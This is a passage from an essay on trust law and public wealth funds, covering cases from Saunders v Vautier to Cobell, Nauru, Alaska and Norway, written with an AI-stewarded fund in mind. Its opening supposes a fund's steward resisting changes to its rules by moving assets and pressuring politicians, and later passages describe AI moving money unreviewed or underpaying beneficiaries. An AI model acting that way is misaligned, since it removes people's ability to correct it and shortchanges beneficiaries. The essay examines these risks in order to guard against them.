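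But a very large fund has ways to make that less likely. It could move its assets to a friendlier country, use its votes in AI companies to influence politicians, or remind several hundred million voters that it provides their yearly payment. Even a loyal steward could do these things, because if it sincerely wanted to carry out its founders' wishes, it would have a good reason to prevent anyone from changing them.

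The same methods could protect things worth keeping. Founders might want a ban on excluding people by race or religion to last as long as the fund, and many of their descendants would be grateful. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make a similar point about liberal democracy, which may need some kind of stability to survive.

### Agreements that have to come early

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that it is sometimes a mistake to leave big decisions to future people, even if they will know more. Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows how things will turn out. For example, an insurer will cover a house before lightning strikes it but not afterwards.

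In the paper's main example, the United States and China each have a 50% chance of pulling so far ahead in AI that the winner ends up with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. They could instead agree to take 5,000 each. Suppose each country values every tenfold increase in resources equally (economists call this logarithmic utility). Counting in powers of ten, winning is worth 4 and losing is worth 0, so the gamble is worth 2 on average, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. The agreement gives each country fifty times that amount.

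The opportunity does not last, because a side that came to believe it had more than about a 92% chance of winning would do better to refuse an even split.

The Windfall Clause depends on companies signing before they know which of them will make enormous profits. Once one company had made those profits, it would never sign. So a fund for everyone may need founders who bind themselves early and for a long time.

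Forethought's basic case for a deal is that all parties gain and nobody else is hurt, which is true if the alternative is one country taking everything. But an even split between two countries leaves out the other six billion or so people, who might have done better under a broader agreement a few years later. Someone also has to enforce the deal, and a reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of the paper, objected that powerful parties have often broken their promises once they no longer needed the other side. The paper discusses mutual inspection and jointly built AI enforcers, but leaves it fairly uncertain whether they would work.

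The paper also warns that people may sign away too much before they understand what they have. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost at once for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. The paper suggests capping the share of future resources that anyone can commit, perhaps at 10%, and cancelling deals that were clearly foolish when people made them. A fund could apply the first idea by forbidding people to sell their future payments.

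### What should expire?

Another safeguard in the paper is an expiry date. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, which may have persuaded countries to sign before they knew what the continent was worth. But if one party has become much stronger by the time a deal expires, it can demand better terms, and if everyone knows the date, they may race to be in the strongest position when it arrives. A Windfall Clause that lapsed after 20 years would give companies a reason to delay their profits until after it ended.

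A collective fund can avoid much of this by setting separate rules for who pays in and how the money is used. The founders' promises to contribute should last, because they are valuable only if the winner cannot leave. The spending rules do not need to be permanent, and the founders' ignorance does the most harm there. Forethought similarly suggests that early deals could settle who owns resources without settling what anyone does with them.

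The fund itself should probably not expire either. When a family trust ends, the trustees hand the property to whoever is then entitled to it. If a $7 trillion national fund did the same, each American alive on that date would receive about $20,000, and everyone born afterwards would receive nothing. As the date approached, people would have a strong incentive to let the fund end.

The remaining terms, the spending rules and the steward's appointment, could lapse unless the living renew them. This is stricter than the ten-yearly review of a fund's purpose, because the old rules continue if a review ends in deadlock. With an expiry date, people who want to keep the founders' rules have to win agreement for them again. The founders would need to specify what happens if no side wins agreement. A simple fallback, such as equal payments at a cautious percentage of the fund, would let payments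 continue without leaving the decision to the steward. Different rules could also expire in different years, so that people would have less reason to race for influence before any single date.

The length of the period can follow the reasoning behind the old rule. Judges tied that rule to lives in being because a settlor could know only the people alive at the time. For a whole population, the nearest equivalent is the point at which most living people were born after the fund began. The world's median age is about 31 and rising, so a fund founded now would reach that point around 2060. Any AI system trained on the founders' words could advise until then. After that, it should need the majority's permission to continue, because it would be explaining the wishes of the dead to people who had never had a chance to vote for or against them.

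## How have beneficiaries lost control of private and charitable trustees?

If Tom neglects the flat, Maya can go to court over his accounts or any losses. Under English law, she may also be able to end the trust once she is an adult and take the flat from him. Settlors, trustees and legislatures have found ways to weaken or remove each of these powers, often without breaking any law.

Court cases show how trusts fail, but not how often. Well-run trusts seldom come before a judge, and neither do badly run ones if the beneficiaries never find out. A few American states now seal lawsuits about trusts, either automatically or on request. According to a review in Jotwell, Weisbord, Horton and Cahn examined 1,431 trust cases filed in San Francisco between 2014 and 2020 and found only eight requests for secrecy, most of which the judges refused. In a state that seals such cases automatically, the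 public might never have heard of any of these 1,431 cases.

### Ending the trust

*Saunders v Vautier* (1841) concerned shares that trustees were to hold for Vautier until he was 25. When he became an adult at 21, he asked for them immediately, and the court agreed. A paper for the Hong Kong Legislative Council explains that he had an absolute interest in the shares, so nobody else had a claim that the delay could protect. Several adults can do the same if they together own the whole trust and all agree, according to a study for the Alberta Law Reform Institute. They can also rewrite the trust's terms, whatever the settlor wanted.

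Under this rule, Maya could demand the flat at 18, provided nobody else was due to receive it if she died before 25. If Ruth had named a cousin as a substitute, the cousin would have to agree too.

American courts mostly took the opposite view. Wilbur Claflin left his son Adelbert a third of the money from his estate, to be paid as $10,000 at 21, $10,000 at 25 and the rest at 30. Adelbert collected the first payment and sued for everything else. In *Claflin v. Claflin* (1889), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court accepted that no one else had any interest in the money but still made him wait. The judges thought a father could attach conditions to his own property, and that Adelbert was less likely to waste the money while the trustees held it. They admitted that he could sell his interest or lose it to creditors in the meantime, so the delay protected him less than his father probably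 hoped.

Most American courts still follow *Claflin*. After the settlor dies, beneficiaries usually cannot end a trust early, even if they all agree, when doing so would defeat one of its important purposes.

The beneficiaries of a fund for all humanity could not use even the English rule. There are nearly six billion adults, so if one in a million refused, almost 6,000 people would have to change their minds. Children and people not yet born could not consent. As a Canadian judgment quoted in Alexi's *The right of a beneficiary to variate or terminate a trust* explains, a court can sometimes consent for them, but only if the change is for their benefit. Dividing a permanent fund among the living would leave the unborn with nothing, so a judge could hardly approve it on their behalf.

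It may be good that one generation could not cash in the fund. But Tom has a reason to listen to Maya if she can take the flat from him when she turns 18, and the trustee of a global fund would have no such reason. A power to replace the trustee by majority vote would give the trustee some reason to listen without ending the fund.

Meanwhile, trustees have gained new powers over beneficiaries. Crawford (2019), in *Less Trust Means More Trusts*, describes "decanting", which lets trustees in some American states move property from one trust into another with entirely different terms. A Bermuda trustee went further in 2005, using a power to add and exclude beneficiaries to remove every member of the family the trust had been set up for, add a purpose trust as a beneficiary and give it all the money. The family won 17 years later, when the Privy Council, Bermuda's final court of appeal, held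 in *Grand View Private Trust Co Ltd and another v Wen-Young Wong* (2022) that the trustee had misused its power.

### Seeing the accounts

Maya can't tell whether Tom is cheating her unless she knows what he has received and spent. English judges traditionally treated a beneficiary's right to see the trust's papers as part of owning the property. That reasoning was hard to apply to discretionary trusts, where no beneficiary owns a fixed share.

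Vadim Schmidt was 19 when his father, a director of the Russian oil company Lukoil, died unexpectedly in Moscow in 1997. His father had helped to set up two trusts in the Isle of Man, which had received more than $105 million. One of them named a group of Lukoil executives and the Royal National Lifeboat Institution, a British sea rescue charity, as its beneficiaries. The trustee company paid Vadim about $14.6 million as administrator of his father's estate. It also gave him documents under a court order, with parts blotted out. The island's appeal court refused his request for full accounts.

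The Privy Council's *Schmidt v Rosewood Trust* (2003) reversed that decision. Maitland Chambers' *Vadim Schmidt v Rosewood Trust Ltd* explains that a court can order disclosure because it supervises trusts, whether or not the person asking owns part of the property. This let more people ask for information but gave them no automatic right to receive it. A judge has to weigh each request against other people's privacy. Vadim could pay Ernst & Young to examine what he had been given, but few people with a possible claim on a global fund could afford to start such a case.

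Many settlors write a "wish letter" telling the trustees how they would like them to use their discretion. In *Breakspear and others v Ackland and Another* (2008), an English judge held that trustees generally need not show this letter to beneficiaries merely because they ask. An AI steward's nearest equivalent would be the private guidance its founders used to train or instruct it. That guidance could affect payments more than the published charter does, so the charter should require the founders to publish it.

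A "silent trust" goes further by keeping its existence from the beneficiaries, so they don't know to ask for accounts. Some American states let settlors do this for a limited time, and others indefinitely. A parent might reasonably worry that a 19-year-old who learns about a fortune will drop out of university, but hiding it from a 45-year-old is harder to justify.

Beneficiaries can know that a trust exists and still be unable to find out what it should contain, as happened to Native Americans whose accounts the United States government held. A fund that paid the whole public could have the same problem, even though nobody could hide its existence.

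### Being repaid

A beneficiary who proves that a trustee was careless may still recover nothing, because many trusts contain an exculpatory clause, which frees the trustee from liability for some breaches of duty. The leading English case is *Armitage v Nurse* (1997), decided by the Court of Appeal.

Paula Armitage was 17 when a court approved a division of her family's farmland in 1984. Her mother took part of the land outright, and trustees held the rest for Paula. Paula later alleged that the trustees had hired a company owned by her mother and grandmother to farm her land and had failed to supervise it. The trustees sold the land in 1987 for £299,000, which was £175,000 less than its 1984 valuation. Her mother's land had risen in value over the same period, but according to Paula, the trustees never investigated the difference.

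Clause 15 of the trust document excused each trustee from any loss not caused by "his own actual fraud". Lord Justice Millett held that this protected trustees even if they had been "indolent, imprudent, lacking in diligence, negligent or wilful", so long as they had been honest. He agreed that an arrangement is not a trust unless it has an "irreducible core" of duties that beneficiaries can enforce. But he thought this core needed to include only honesty and good faith, not skill, care or prudence.

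The clause would not protect a trustee who planned to be careless because he was relying on it, since that would be reckless. A trustee also could not use it to keep land he had bought from the trust, because the clause covered claims for loss, and cancelling a sale is a different remedy. In the example of Harbour's sale of Alder shares, a clause like this would leave the rule against conflicts of interest in place but excuse Harbour from paying the $5 billion it had lost through carelessness.

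Millett's test would especially favor a trustee that relied on AI. He defined dishonesty as knowing that an action is against the beneficiaries' interests, or not caring whether it is. A corporate trustee that sincerely believed its AI system gave good advice would rarely meet that definition, no matter how bad the advice was.

Millett acknowledged a widespread view that such clauses had gone too far, particularly for paid professionals. A 1989 Jersey law had already stopped trustees from excusing their own gross negligence. Millett thought any similar change in England was a matter for Parliament, which has not passed a general ban.

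### Trusts in which nobody is responsible

Some American states let trusts hold trustees to less than Millett's minimum. The lawyer Matthew Erskine reports in FFI Practitioner that Tennessee has removed good faith from its list of duties that a settlor cannot waive. Delaware lets a trust excuse everything short of "willful misconduct", which it defines very narrowly.

In April 2026, Erskine warned about what could happen if trustees used AI under such rules. In his example, a trust director with no fiduciary duties lets an AI system move a family's money without review, so the director and the trustee both have an excuse if something goes wrong. The trust is also silent, so if the system relies on bad data and loses a fortune, the family does not know it has lost anything.

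Erskine says that several states already permit every part of this arrangement. He adds that people tend to accept a computer's recommendation even when it is wrong, and he expects them to check it less carefully if they cannot be punished for a mistake. Demand for AI is growing among the very rich. A 2025 UBS survey of 317 family offices, the firms that manage rich families' money, found that more than 80% expected to invest in AI within two to three years.

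His example is hypothetical, though, and he cites no case in which all of this has happened. He also combines the weakest rules he can find. The uniform act on directed trusts, adopted in many states, generally gives a trust director the same fiduciary duties as a trustee and does not excuse a trustee who takes part in the director's wilful misconduct. But a settlor can choose a state that has not adopted the act, and the founders of a collective fund could do the same.

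Defenders say these terms lower costs and respect settlors' wishes. Tom might refuse to help his sister if he could lose his house over one honest mistake, and a bank would charge more to take the same risk. Splitting the work between specialists can also be cheaper than paying one firm to do it all. And if Ruth is giving away her own flat, she can arguably decide how carefully Tom must look after it. An English judge accepted much the same argument in 1861.

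The cost argument is reasonable for a small trust that might otherwise have no trustee. The argument from Ruth's wishes is weaker than it sounds, because settlors do not always really choose these terms. In Paula's case, the clause came from a standard book of legal forms, and lawyers for the trustees of the old family trust appear to have drafted the document. The law treated Paula as one of the settlors, although she was 17 and other people had approved the terms for her. The public would have even less say in a collective fund's terms. Its founders would save money by accepting a lower standard of care, while everyone else took the risk. Jersey's rule would be a better starting point, since it lets a trust's terms excuse trustees for ordinary mistakes but not for gross negligence.

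### Who can sue a charity?

A pupil at a charitable school usually cannot sue the trustees who run its endowment. It is generally up to the attorney general to sue, or to a fellow trustee if the breach is serious. Millions of people might one day benefit from a large charity, and if all of them could sue, the trustees might spend more on legal fees than on the charity's work.

But under this restriction, trustees may have little to fear if one official is busy, uninterested or friendly with them. Some American states have therefore given donors standing, the right to bring a claim. The Uniform Trust Code, which 36 states have adopted, lets the person who created a charitable trust (the settlor) enforce it, and a few states extend similar rights to a dead donor's family. Nancy McLaughlin, whose work Jotwell reviewed in September 2026, argues that donor lawsuits make up for weak official oversight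 and have not become excessive. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI raised a related question about donors' rights. But a fund built from taxes has no donor in this sense, and a company that donated its own shares might have little reason to complain if the fund were lenient with it.

### The Bishop Estate

The Bishop Estate, Hawaii's richest charity, shows that a public enforcer may do little for a very long time. Princess Bernice Pauahi Bishop, the last direct descendant of King Kamehameha I, died in 1884 and left about a tenth of Hawaii's land in trust to support the Kamehameha Schools. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *In Unusual Move, Hawaii Seeks to Remove Trustees of Embattled Bishop Estate* put the trust's value at about $10 billion in 1998, though other estimates were nearer $8 billion. The trust owned shopping centres, oil and gas wells, and 11% of the investment bank Goldman Sachs.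 The main campus taught about 3,000 children of Hawaiian descent.

Five trustees ran the estate. *Broken Trust* (King, Kekumano and colleagues, 1997), a newspaper essay by a federal judge, a priest and three other prominent local people, reported that each had received an average of $900,000 a year over the previous three years. The princess's will contained nothing about pay. Together the trustees received about $4.5 million a year, less than 0.1% of the estate's value, so their investment decisions could do the schools far more financial harm than their salaries could.

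In 1989, for example, trustees personally invested more than $2 million in a Texas gas venture in which the estate had also invested. The estate's investment grew to $85 million, of which its lawyer expected to recover at most $20 million. The trustees might have put in more of the estate's money to rescue their own. Whatever their motive, the duty of loyalty barred them from creating that conflict of interest. A court eventually ordered them never to invest alongside the estate again.

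The way Hawaii chose the trustees made them hard to challenge. The justices of the state Supreme Court picked them, supposedly as private individuals, and then heard cases about the estate in their official role. The estate had come before them at least 18 times in 13 years. King and colleagues also described a circle of appointments. Gerard Jervis had served on the commission that shortlisted candidates for the Supreme Court, and the justices later made him a trustee. Two other trustees, Henry Peters and Richard Wong, had led the two houses of the state legislature, which gave them a say in choosing the commission's members.

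In 1994 the justices asked a panel of community leaders to suggest a new trustee. Most of the panel did not want another politician and left Governor John Waihee off its list of five. According to the essay, the justices read the list in silence until one of them asked, "Where's his name?" They rejected the list and chose Jervis, a friend of Waihee's.

A court-appointed reviewer, called a master, examined the trustees' work each year. Masters asked for a long-term plan in 1992, 1993 and 1995, but the trustees never adopted one. One former master said the job was too big to do properly, and that the trustees could wait for any master to leave. The estate did not rely on donations, so the trustees did not risk losing donors. The pupils generally had no right to sue, and no attorney general had ever gone to court to remove a trustee.

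### How the trustees fell

The scandal began at the school, where staff, parents and former pupils accused a trustee, Lokelani Lindsey, of interfering in how it was run. The Los Angeles Times' *Trustees of Hawaii’s Bishop Estate Come Under Increasing Fire* describes how she summoned the student body president, Kamani Kuala'au, after he helped draft a letter supporting the school's president. He said she questioned him for two and a half hours, and he left in tears.

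*Broken Trust* appeared on 9 August 1997. Three days later, Governor Ben Cayetano opened an investigation (Honolulu Star-Bulletin, *Legacy Betrayed*, 2006). In September 1998, his attorney general, Margery Bronster, asked a court to remove all five trustees. She accused them of overpaying themselves, mismanaging the estate and withholding more than $350 million of income that they should have spent on the schools, equal to more than $100,000 for each child on the main campus.

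The trustees could use the estate's money and influence to resist. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Misplaced Trust*, Bronster investigated whether they had spent more than $1 million of the estate's money fighting a federal law against excessive pay at charities. In April 1999 the state Senate refused to confirm her for another term. Her successor's office continued the case, but a public enforcer whose job depends on politicians is in a weak position against trustees who used to lead those politicians.

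The trustees found it harder to resist the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, which threatened to end the estate's tax exemption unless they left. On 6 May 1999 a judge permanently removed Lindsey in a case brought by two fellow trustees. The next day, Judge Kevin Chang temporarily removed Lindsey, Peters, Wong and Jervis, and accepted the resignation of the fifth trustee, Oswald Stender, who had helped to expose the others. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Trustees Ousted in Hawaii* reports that Chang cited the removed trustees' "inaction and indifference". None of the five returned as a trustee.

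The trustees' lawyers argued, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scandal-Beset Hawaiian Charity's Trustees Exit*, that the IRS demand was close to extortion and that the board had made the estate richer than ever. The estate had just earned $600 million from Goldman Sachs shares and still held $1.5 billion worth. The lawyers had a point about the threat, since losing the tax exemption could have cost the estate tens of millions of dollars a year and punished the pupils for what the trustees had done. But high returns did not answer the complaint that too little of the money had reached the schools. An AI steward could likewise earn high returns while paying too little to its beneficiaries.

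A grand jury had also indicted Wong and Peters on theft charges, which the courts later dismissed. *Insurer to Pay $25-Million to Settle Dispute in Hawaii* (Greene, 2000) reported a proposed settlement of the attorney general's claims against the former trustees. The estate's own insurer would pay, so the estate may have partly funded its own compensation through its premiums. The estate had separately agreed to pay the IRS $9 million.

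The reforms lasted longer. The Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's *20 Years Ago, Bishop Estate Scandal Led to Strict Charities Oversight* (2017) records that the state created a permanent group to regulate charities. The justices also gave up choosing trustees. By June 2021 the endowment was worth about $14.7 billion. But Kamehameha Schools' *Trustees Petition for Review of Trustee Selection Process and Trustee Terms* (2022) described the trust as having "no ascertainable beneficiaries", so its pupils still depend largely on the attorney general.

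Students and teachers noticed something was wrong because they dealt with a trustee in person. Most beneficiaries of a national fund would see only a yearly payment. If its steward held back $350 million, as Bronster said the Bishop trustees had, each American would receive about a dollar less.

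## What happened when governments held wealth in trust for whole peoples?

The Bishop trustees lost their positions because a state attorney general and the federal tax authority pursued them. When a government is itself the trustee, it writes the trust's terms, controls the budget for any investigation, and can change the law if it loses in court. Governments have still held land, oil revenue and mining royalties for whole peoples. One island lost nearly all its savings, while Norway has preserved its oil fund.

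### Is a government a fiduciary?

Some legal scholars think every government is a fiduciary. Criddle and Fox-Decent (2016) argue in *Fiduciaries of humanity* that a state's authority comes from its responsibility to respect, protect and fulfil its people's human rights. On this view, a government that abuses its people exceeds its authority, much as Tom would if he sold Maya's flat to pay his own debts.

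Eyal Benvenisti argues in *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013) that governments should also consider people abroad, even when no treaty requires it. He compares the old idea of sovereignty to owning a large estate cut off from its neighbours by rivers or deserts, whereas countries now affect each other far more. According to a post on Opinio Juris, an international law blog, the idea gives foreigners a voice in a state's decisions but gives other states no excuse to intervene. Benvenisti (2026) notes that the International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity" in a 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, in discussing fairness between generations.

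According to an account from Tel Aviv University, empires also used the language of trusteeship to justify paternalism toward conquered peoples, which made it easier to exploit them.

In *The false promise of fiduciary government*, Davis doubts that courts can make much use of the theory that governments owe fiduciary duties to their people. A private trustee serves a definite group of people, and a judge can usually assess his work against one aim, such as looking after their money. A government serves people who want incompatible things, so a judge who ordered a legislature to be loyal to everyone would have to decide, for example, whether farmers or city dwellers should get the water.

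Davis cites an American fraud law that protects the public's right to "honest services" from officials. In the 1970s, prosecutors began using it against officials who had taken no bribe. One court held that a governor of Maryland could be guilty for promoting a law that helped his friends in the racetrack business. Critics objected that favouring allies was an ordinary part of politics, and in 2010 the Supreme Court limited the law to bribes and kickbacks. Judges had no agreed standard for loyalty to the public, although they could recognise a corrupt payment.

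Miller and Gold partly answer this by pointing out that many fiduciaries, such as charity trustees, serve a purpose instead of particular people. But a judge applying a purpose such as "the public good" would still have to choose between farmers and city dwellers.

Davis's objection is much weaker when a government holds a separate pool of money and only has to invest it and pay it out. He accepts that the US government's management of Native American property takes the form of an ordinary trust. This makes that management the best test of whether courts will hold a government to a trustee's duties.

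### Cobell and the missing accounts

In 1887 Congress began dividing tribal land into plots for individual Native Americans. The government kept legal title to the plots and was supposed to pass on the income from grazing, timber and oil through individual accounts. As the owners died, their heirs inherited smaller and smaller shares, until there were more than 1.4 million fractional interests in 58,000 tracts.

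The Congressional Research Service's *The Indian Trust Fund Litigation* (2012) reports that the government admitted it did not know exactly how many accounts it was supposed to run or the correct balance of each. The Treasury had also let staff destroy documents more than six years and seven months old.

A 1994 statute required the Interior Department to account for the money. Two years later, Elouise Cobell, a banker from the Blackfeet Nation in Montana, sued with other account holders. At first, they asked the government only to show what it had received and paid out, and to cover their legal costs.

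A judge ruled in 1999 that the government had breached its duties. In 2003 he ordered an accounting that went back to 1887, and a month later Congress passed a law suspending any obligation to do it. When the suspension ended, he issued the order again. The appeals court struck it down because the order would have raised the cost from $335 million over five years to more than $10 billion.

A second judge concluded in 2008 that a proper accounting was impossible with the money Congress was likely to provide, and turned to compensation. The department had credited only 77% of the money it collected to individual accounts. It said that much of the rest belonged to tribes or other people and had only passed through. The account holders put the shortfall at $3.6 billion over 122 years and wanted another $43.4 billion for the government's use of the money. The judge awarded them $455.6 million,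 about 1% of what they sought.

If Tom had lost his records and could not explain where some of the rent had gone, a court would normally resolve the doubt against him. The judge gave the account holders only part of this advantage, because he thought applying the rule in full to trusts like these would be unfair.

The account holders then lost even that award on appeal. In *Cobell v. Salazar* (2009), the D.C. Circuit held that the government still owed an accounting, but only the best one it could produce with the money Congress was willing to spend. A complete accounting would have taken about 200 years. The court had already allowed the department to check a sample of about 0.3% of its roughly 25 million transactions under $500, and it agreed that spending billions to recover millions would be "nuts".

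The ruling had some justification, since money spent on searching archives would not have reached any account holder. But it also let the trustee's own legislature decide how thoroughly anyone could check the trustee.

The two sides settled in December 2009 for $3.4 billion. According to FindLaw's *Court Upholds $3.4B Settlement for Native American Tribes*, $1.5 billion was for 300,000 to 500,000 people, or roughly $3,000 to $5,000 each before legal fees. The government would spend the other $1.9 billion buying fractional plots and giving them to tribes. One account holder, Kimberly Craven, objected that the settlement still included no accounting, so nobody could tell who was being overpaid. The courts rejected her challenge.

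Cobell said the sum was "significantly less than the full amount" that people were owed. JURIST's *Obama administration announces $3.4 billion Indian Trust settlement* (2009) quotes her explanation that the group grew smaller every day as elders died. Cobell died in October 2011, 13 months before the settlement became final.

An AI steward could avoid much of this by keeping complete records from the first day, and software can now match 25 million small payments cheaply. But no system could reconstruct papers that the Treasury had destroyed, and Congress could have cut the budget for auditing an AI steward just as easily. The founders of a fund should require it to pay for its own audits, and put that rule where an annual budget law cannot override it.

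### What the Jicarilla Apache could not read

The American government also holds money for tribes as groups. The Jicarilla Apache Nation has a 900,000-acre reservation in New Mexico with timber, gravel, oil and gas, and the government invests the proceeds. The tribe sued in 2002, arguing that the government had earned too little between 1972 and 1992, partly because it kept too much in short-term investments. The tribe asked for the government's internal documents, and the government refused to release 155 of them, mostly on the ground that they were confidential legal advice.

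An ordinary trustee often could not have refused to share the legal advice. If Tom uses rent money to ask a solicitor whether he may replace the boiler, Maya can generally read the reply, because he asked on her behalf and with her money. But if he uses his own money to ask a solicitor whether Maya could sue him, he can keep the answer secret. Two lower courts applied this rule to the government.

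The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the lower courts in *United States v. Jicarilla Apache Nation* (2011). Justice Samuel Alito wrote that Congress had paid the lawyers, and that the government sought their advice partly for its own purposes as a sovereign, since it might have to weigh a tribe's interests against environmental law or another tribe's claims. He also held that the government takes on trust duties to tribes "only to the extent it expressly accepts those responsibilities by statute". Congress can therefore call something a trust without accepting all of a trustee's duties.

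Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented. She thought the government had no conflicting interest when it was simply investing a tribe's money, and warned that the ruling would deprive tribes of evidence in scores of pending cases. I think she was right about these documents, because the government had not claimed that any competing interest affected them. Alito replied that officials could not speak freely to their lawyers if they had to predict which conflicts a court would later recognise. He added that a tribe unhappy with the government could withdraw its money and hire a private trustee. A citizen with a share in a national fund probably could not do this.

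The Court of Federal Claims still awarded the tribe about $21 million in 2013 for poor investment in those two decades. But Alito's broader rule has lasted. In *Arizona v. Navajo Nation* (2023), the Navajo argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that an 1868 treaty obliged the government to take active steps to secure water for them. They lost because the court found no such duty in the treaty's text.

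A court could easily find that the commission in the Sanders bill had competing interests in paying dividends and voting against profitable plans, and let it keep its legal advice secret. If an AI steward had drafted that advice, the public might never learn why the steward recommended a particular vote. The statute creating the fund would need to specify exactly what the public could see.

### The Banabans' phosphate

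About 500 people lived on Banaba, also called Ocean Island, when prospectors found phosphate there in 1900. A British company mined it for fertiliser, and the British, Australian and New Zealand governments later took over the business through the British Phosphate Commissioners. When the islanders eventually refused to give up more land, the colonial government took it without their consent. LawTeacher's *Tito v Waddell (No 2) [1977] Ch 106* (2019) explains that officials were to hold the payments "on trust" for the Banabans, and that the miners were to replant the land afterwards.

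By the 1970s the 2,000 or so Banabans lived on Rabi, an island in Fiji more than a thousand miles away. They sued in London. According to a 1975 newspaper report, *Judge leaves for Ocean Island*, they accused the commissioners of holding down royalties so that farmers in Australia and New Zealand could buy cheap fertiliser. A court would have had little difficulty with a similar claim against Tom if he had let Maya's flat to himself at half the market rent.

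The judge, Sir Robert Megarry, sat for more than a hundred days and visited the island. ICLR's *The Law Reports (Chancery Division)* (1977) records that he distinguished a "trust in the lower sense", the ordinary kind that courts enforce, from a "trust in the higher sense", a governmental obligation that they do not. He held that the Banabans had only the higher kind, so they could not enforce it in court even where a colonial law used the word "trust".

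The Banabans had little more success with their claim over replanting. The commissioners had broken their promise to replant the land, but Megarry would not award the cost of work that nobody was going to do.

The judge suggested that the government might make a voluntary payment instead. A minister replied in the British Parliament that the government had long intended to help, subject to the result of the case (Hansard, 1977). The three governments offered A$10 million, which the Banabans eventually accepted. They received it as a favour, so no court ever decided how much the phosphate should have earned them.

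Megarry and Alito worked in different legal systems, but neither treated the word "trust" in a statute as enough to bind the government. A legislature that wants to bind itself has to state who can sue, for what, and in which court.

### How Nauru lost its fund

The same commissioners mined phosphate on Nauru, 160 miles to the west, and Nauruans ended up in a stronger position because they gained their own state in 1968. They bought the mines soon afterwards. In 1989 Nauru sued Australia at the International Court of Justice over damage from earlier mining. It relied partly on the duties Australia had owed while administering the island for the United Nations. The court let the case proceed, and Australia settled in 1993 for A$107 million. The Banabans could not have brought that case, because only states can sue at that court.

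Nauru also saved part of its mining income in the Nauru Phosphate Royalties Trust, to support the islanders once the phosphate ran out. Down To Earth's *From riches to rags* valued the trust at about $1 billion, or $100,000 for each of 10,000 people. By then, mining had made four-fifths of the island uninhabitable.

Phosphate prices began to fall in about 1988. Nauru's government did not cut its spending to match, and it drew on the trust to cover the difference. The trust's managers also made poor investments, including $2 million in a London musical that flopped. Some of the money was lost to corruption. The government borrowed against the trust's property, and after it defaulted, lenders seized buildings in Australia in 2004, including Nauru House, a Melbourne office tower.

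Nauru's *RONWAN Consolidation Act 2014* provided for the payout of what remained in the landowners' fund and dissolved the trust.

In *A Dark History of the World's Smallest Island Nation*, Dauvergne blames greed, colonial mismanagement and gross incompetence. All three were more dangerous because Nauru had one export and no income tax, so when that export failed, the trust was almost the only money left. Ordinary Nauruans also had less reason to protest than Maya would have, since the overspending paid for their public services.

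Nauru started again in November 2015 with the Intergenerational Trust Fund. According to *Intergenerational Trust Fund for the People of the Republic of Nauru*, a profile from the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds (IFSWF), a committee runs the fund and the government will use the income only after 2035. Foreign donors contribute and have seats on the committee, which makes it harder for a Nauruan government to spend the money early.

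### Alaska's principal and Alaska's dividend

Alaskans voted in 1976 to put at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues into a Permanent Fund. The state constitution lets politicians invest the fund's principal but not spend it. They can spend the earnings, part of which has funded a yearly dividend since 1982.

A statute sets the formula for the dividend. In 2016, with oil revenue down, the legislature approved about $1.362 billion for dividends, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed nearly half. Each eligible Alaskan received $1,022, roughly half what they had expected. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued.

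Alaska's constitution generally forbids the state to reserve revenue for one purpose in advance, so that each legislature can set its own budget. Wielechowski argued that the 1976 amendment had created an exception that made the dividend formula binding. The Alaska Supreme Court disagreed in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). It held that the amendment protected the principal, but that the legislature had to approve the dividend every year like any other spending, and the governor could veto it. The Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto* quotes the complaint that a governor could now "ignore mandatory, statutory language".

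In 1999, more than four in five Alaska voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government services. In 2018 they elected a governor who promised to restore the full dividend, but legislators continued to set the amount each year. For 2026 they chose $1,000, plus a $200 energy payment, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026).

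The fund is doing well. Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026) reports that it was worth $91.9 billion after returning 12.42% in a year. The $3.8 billion transfer was about two-thirds of the state's unrestricted revenue. The 2026 dividends are about $600 million, less than a sixth of the transfer. So Alaskans now get most of the benefit through public services and low taxes. That may be a reasonable choice, but politicians can change it every year.

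The constitutional protection is also incomplete, because it stops politicians from spending the principal but doesn't require them to top it up for inflation. Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026) notes that none of those earnings went into the principal, for the second year running. The earnings are still in the fund, but a future legislature can spend them.

### Norway's restraint

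Norwegians have even less legal protection than Alaskans. The finance ministry owns the assets of their fund, which is not a legal person, and the central bank manages them. Parliament could ignore its 3% guideline and vote to spend the whole fund in next year's budget, and no citizen could sue as a beneficiary to stop it.

Despite this, the fund held 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026, as the broadcaster NRK reported in *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). It had lost 0.5% over the quarter, mainly because rising interest rates lowered the value of its bonds.

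Norwegian politicians have found it easier to leave the money alone for several reasons. The state raises most of its budget from taxes, so it can pay teachers without emptying the fund. The fund invests only abroad, so a minister cannot use it to rescue a factory in her constituency. It also publishes its holdings, and newspapers and opposition parties would notice an investment like the London musical. Norway has also been lucky to have decades of oil income and rising share prices. Its politicians might show less restraint after a long slump.

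### Did rights or politics make the difference?

The table compares the legal claims people had with the political influence they had over whoever held the money.

| Wealth | Could the people sue? | Could they vote out those in charge? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native American accounts | Yes, but Congress limited the remedy | Barely, as a small minority | $3.4 billion settlement, no full accounting |
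| Banaba's phosphate | Not over the "trust" | No | A voluntary A$10 million |
| Nauru's royalties trust | No lawsuit saved it | Yes | Nearly all lost |
| Alaska's Permanent Fund | Not for the full dividend | Yes | Principal kept, dividend unreliable |
| Norway's fund | No | Yes | More than $2 trillion |

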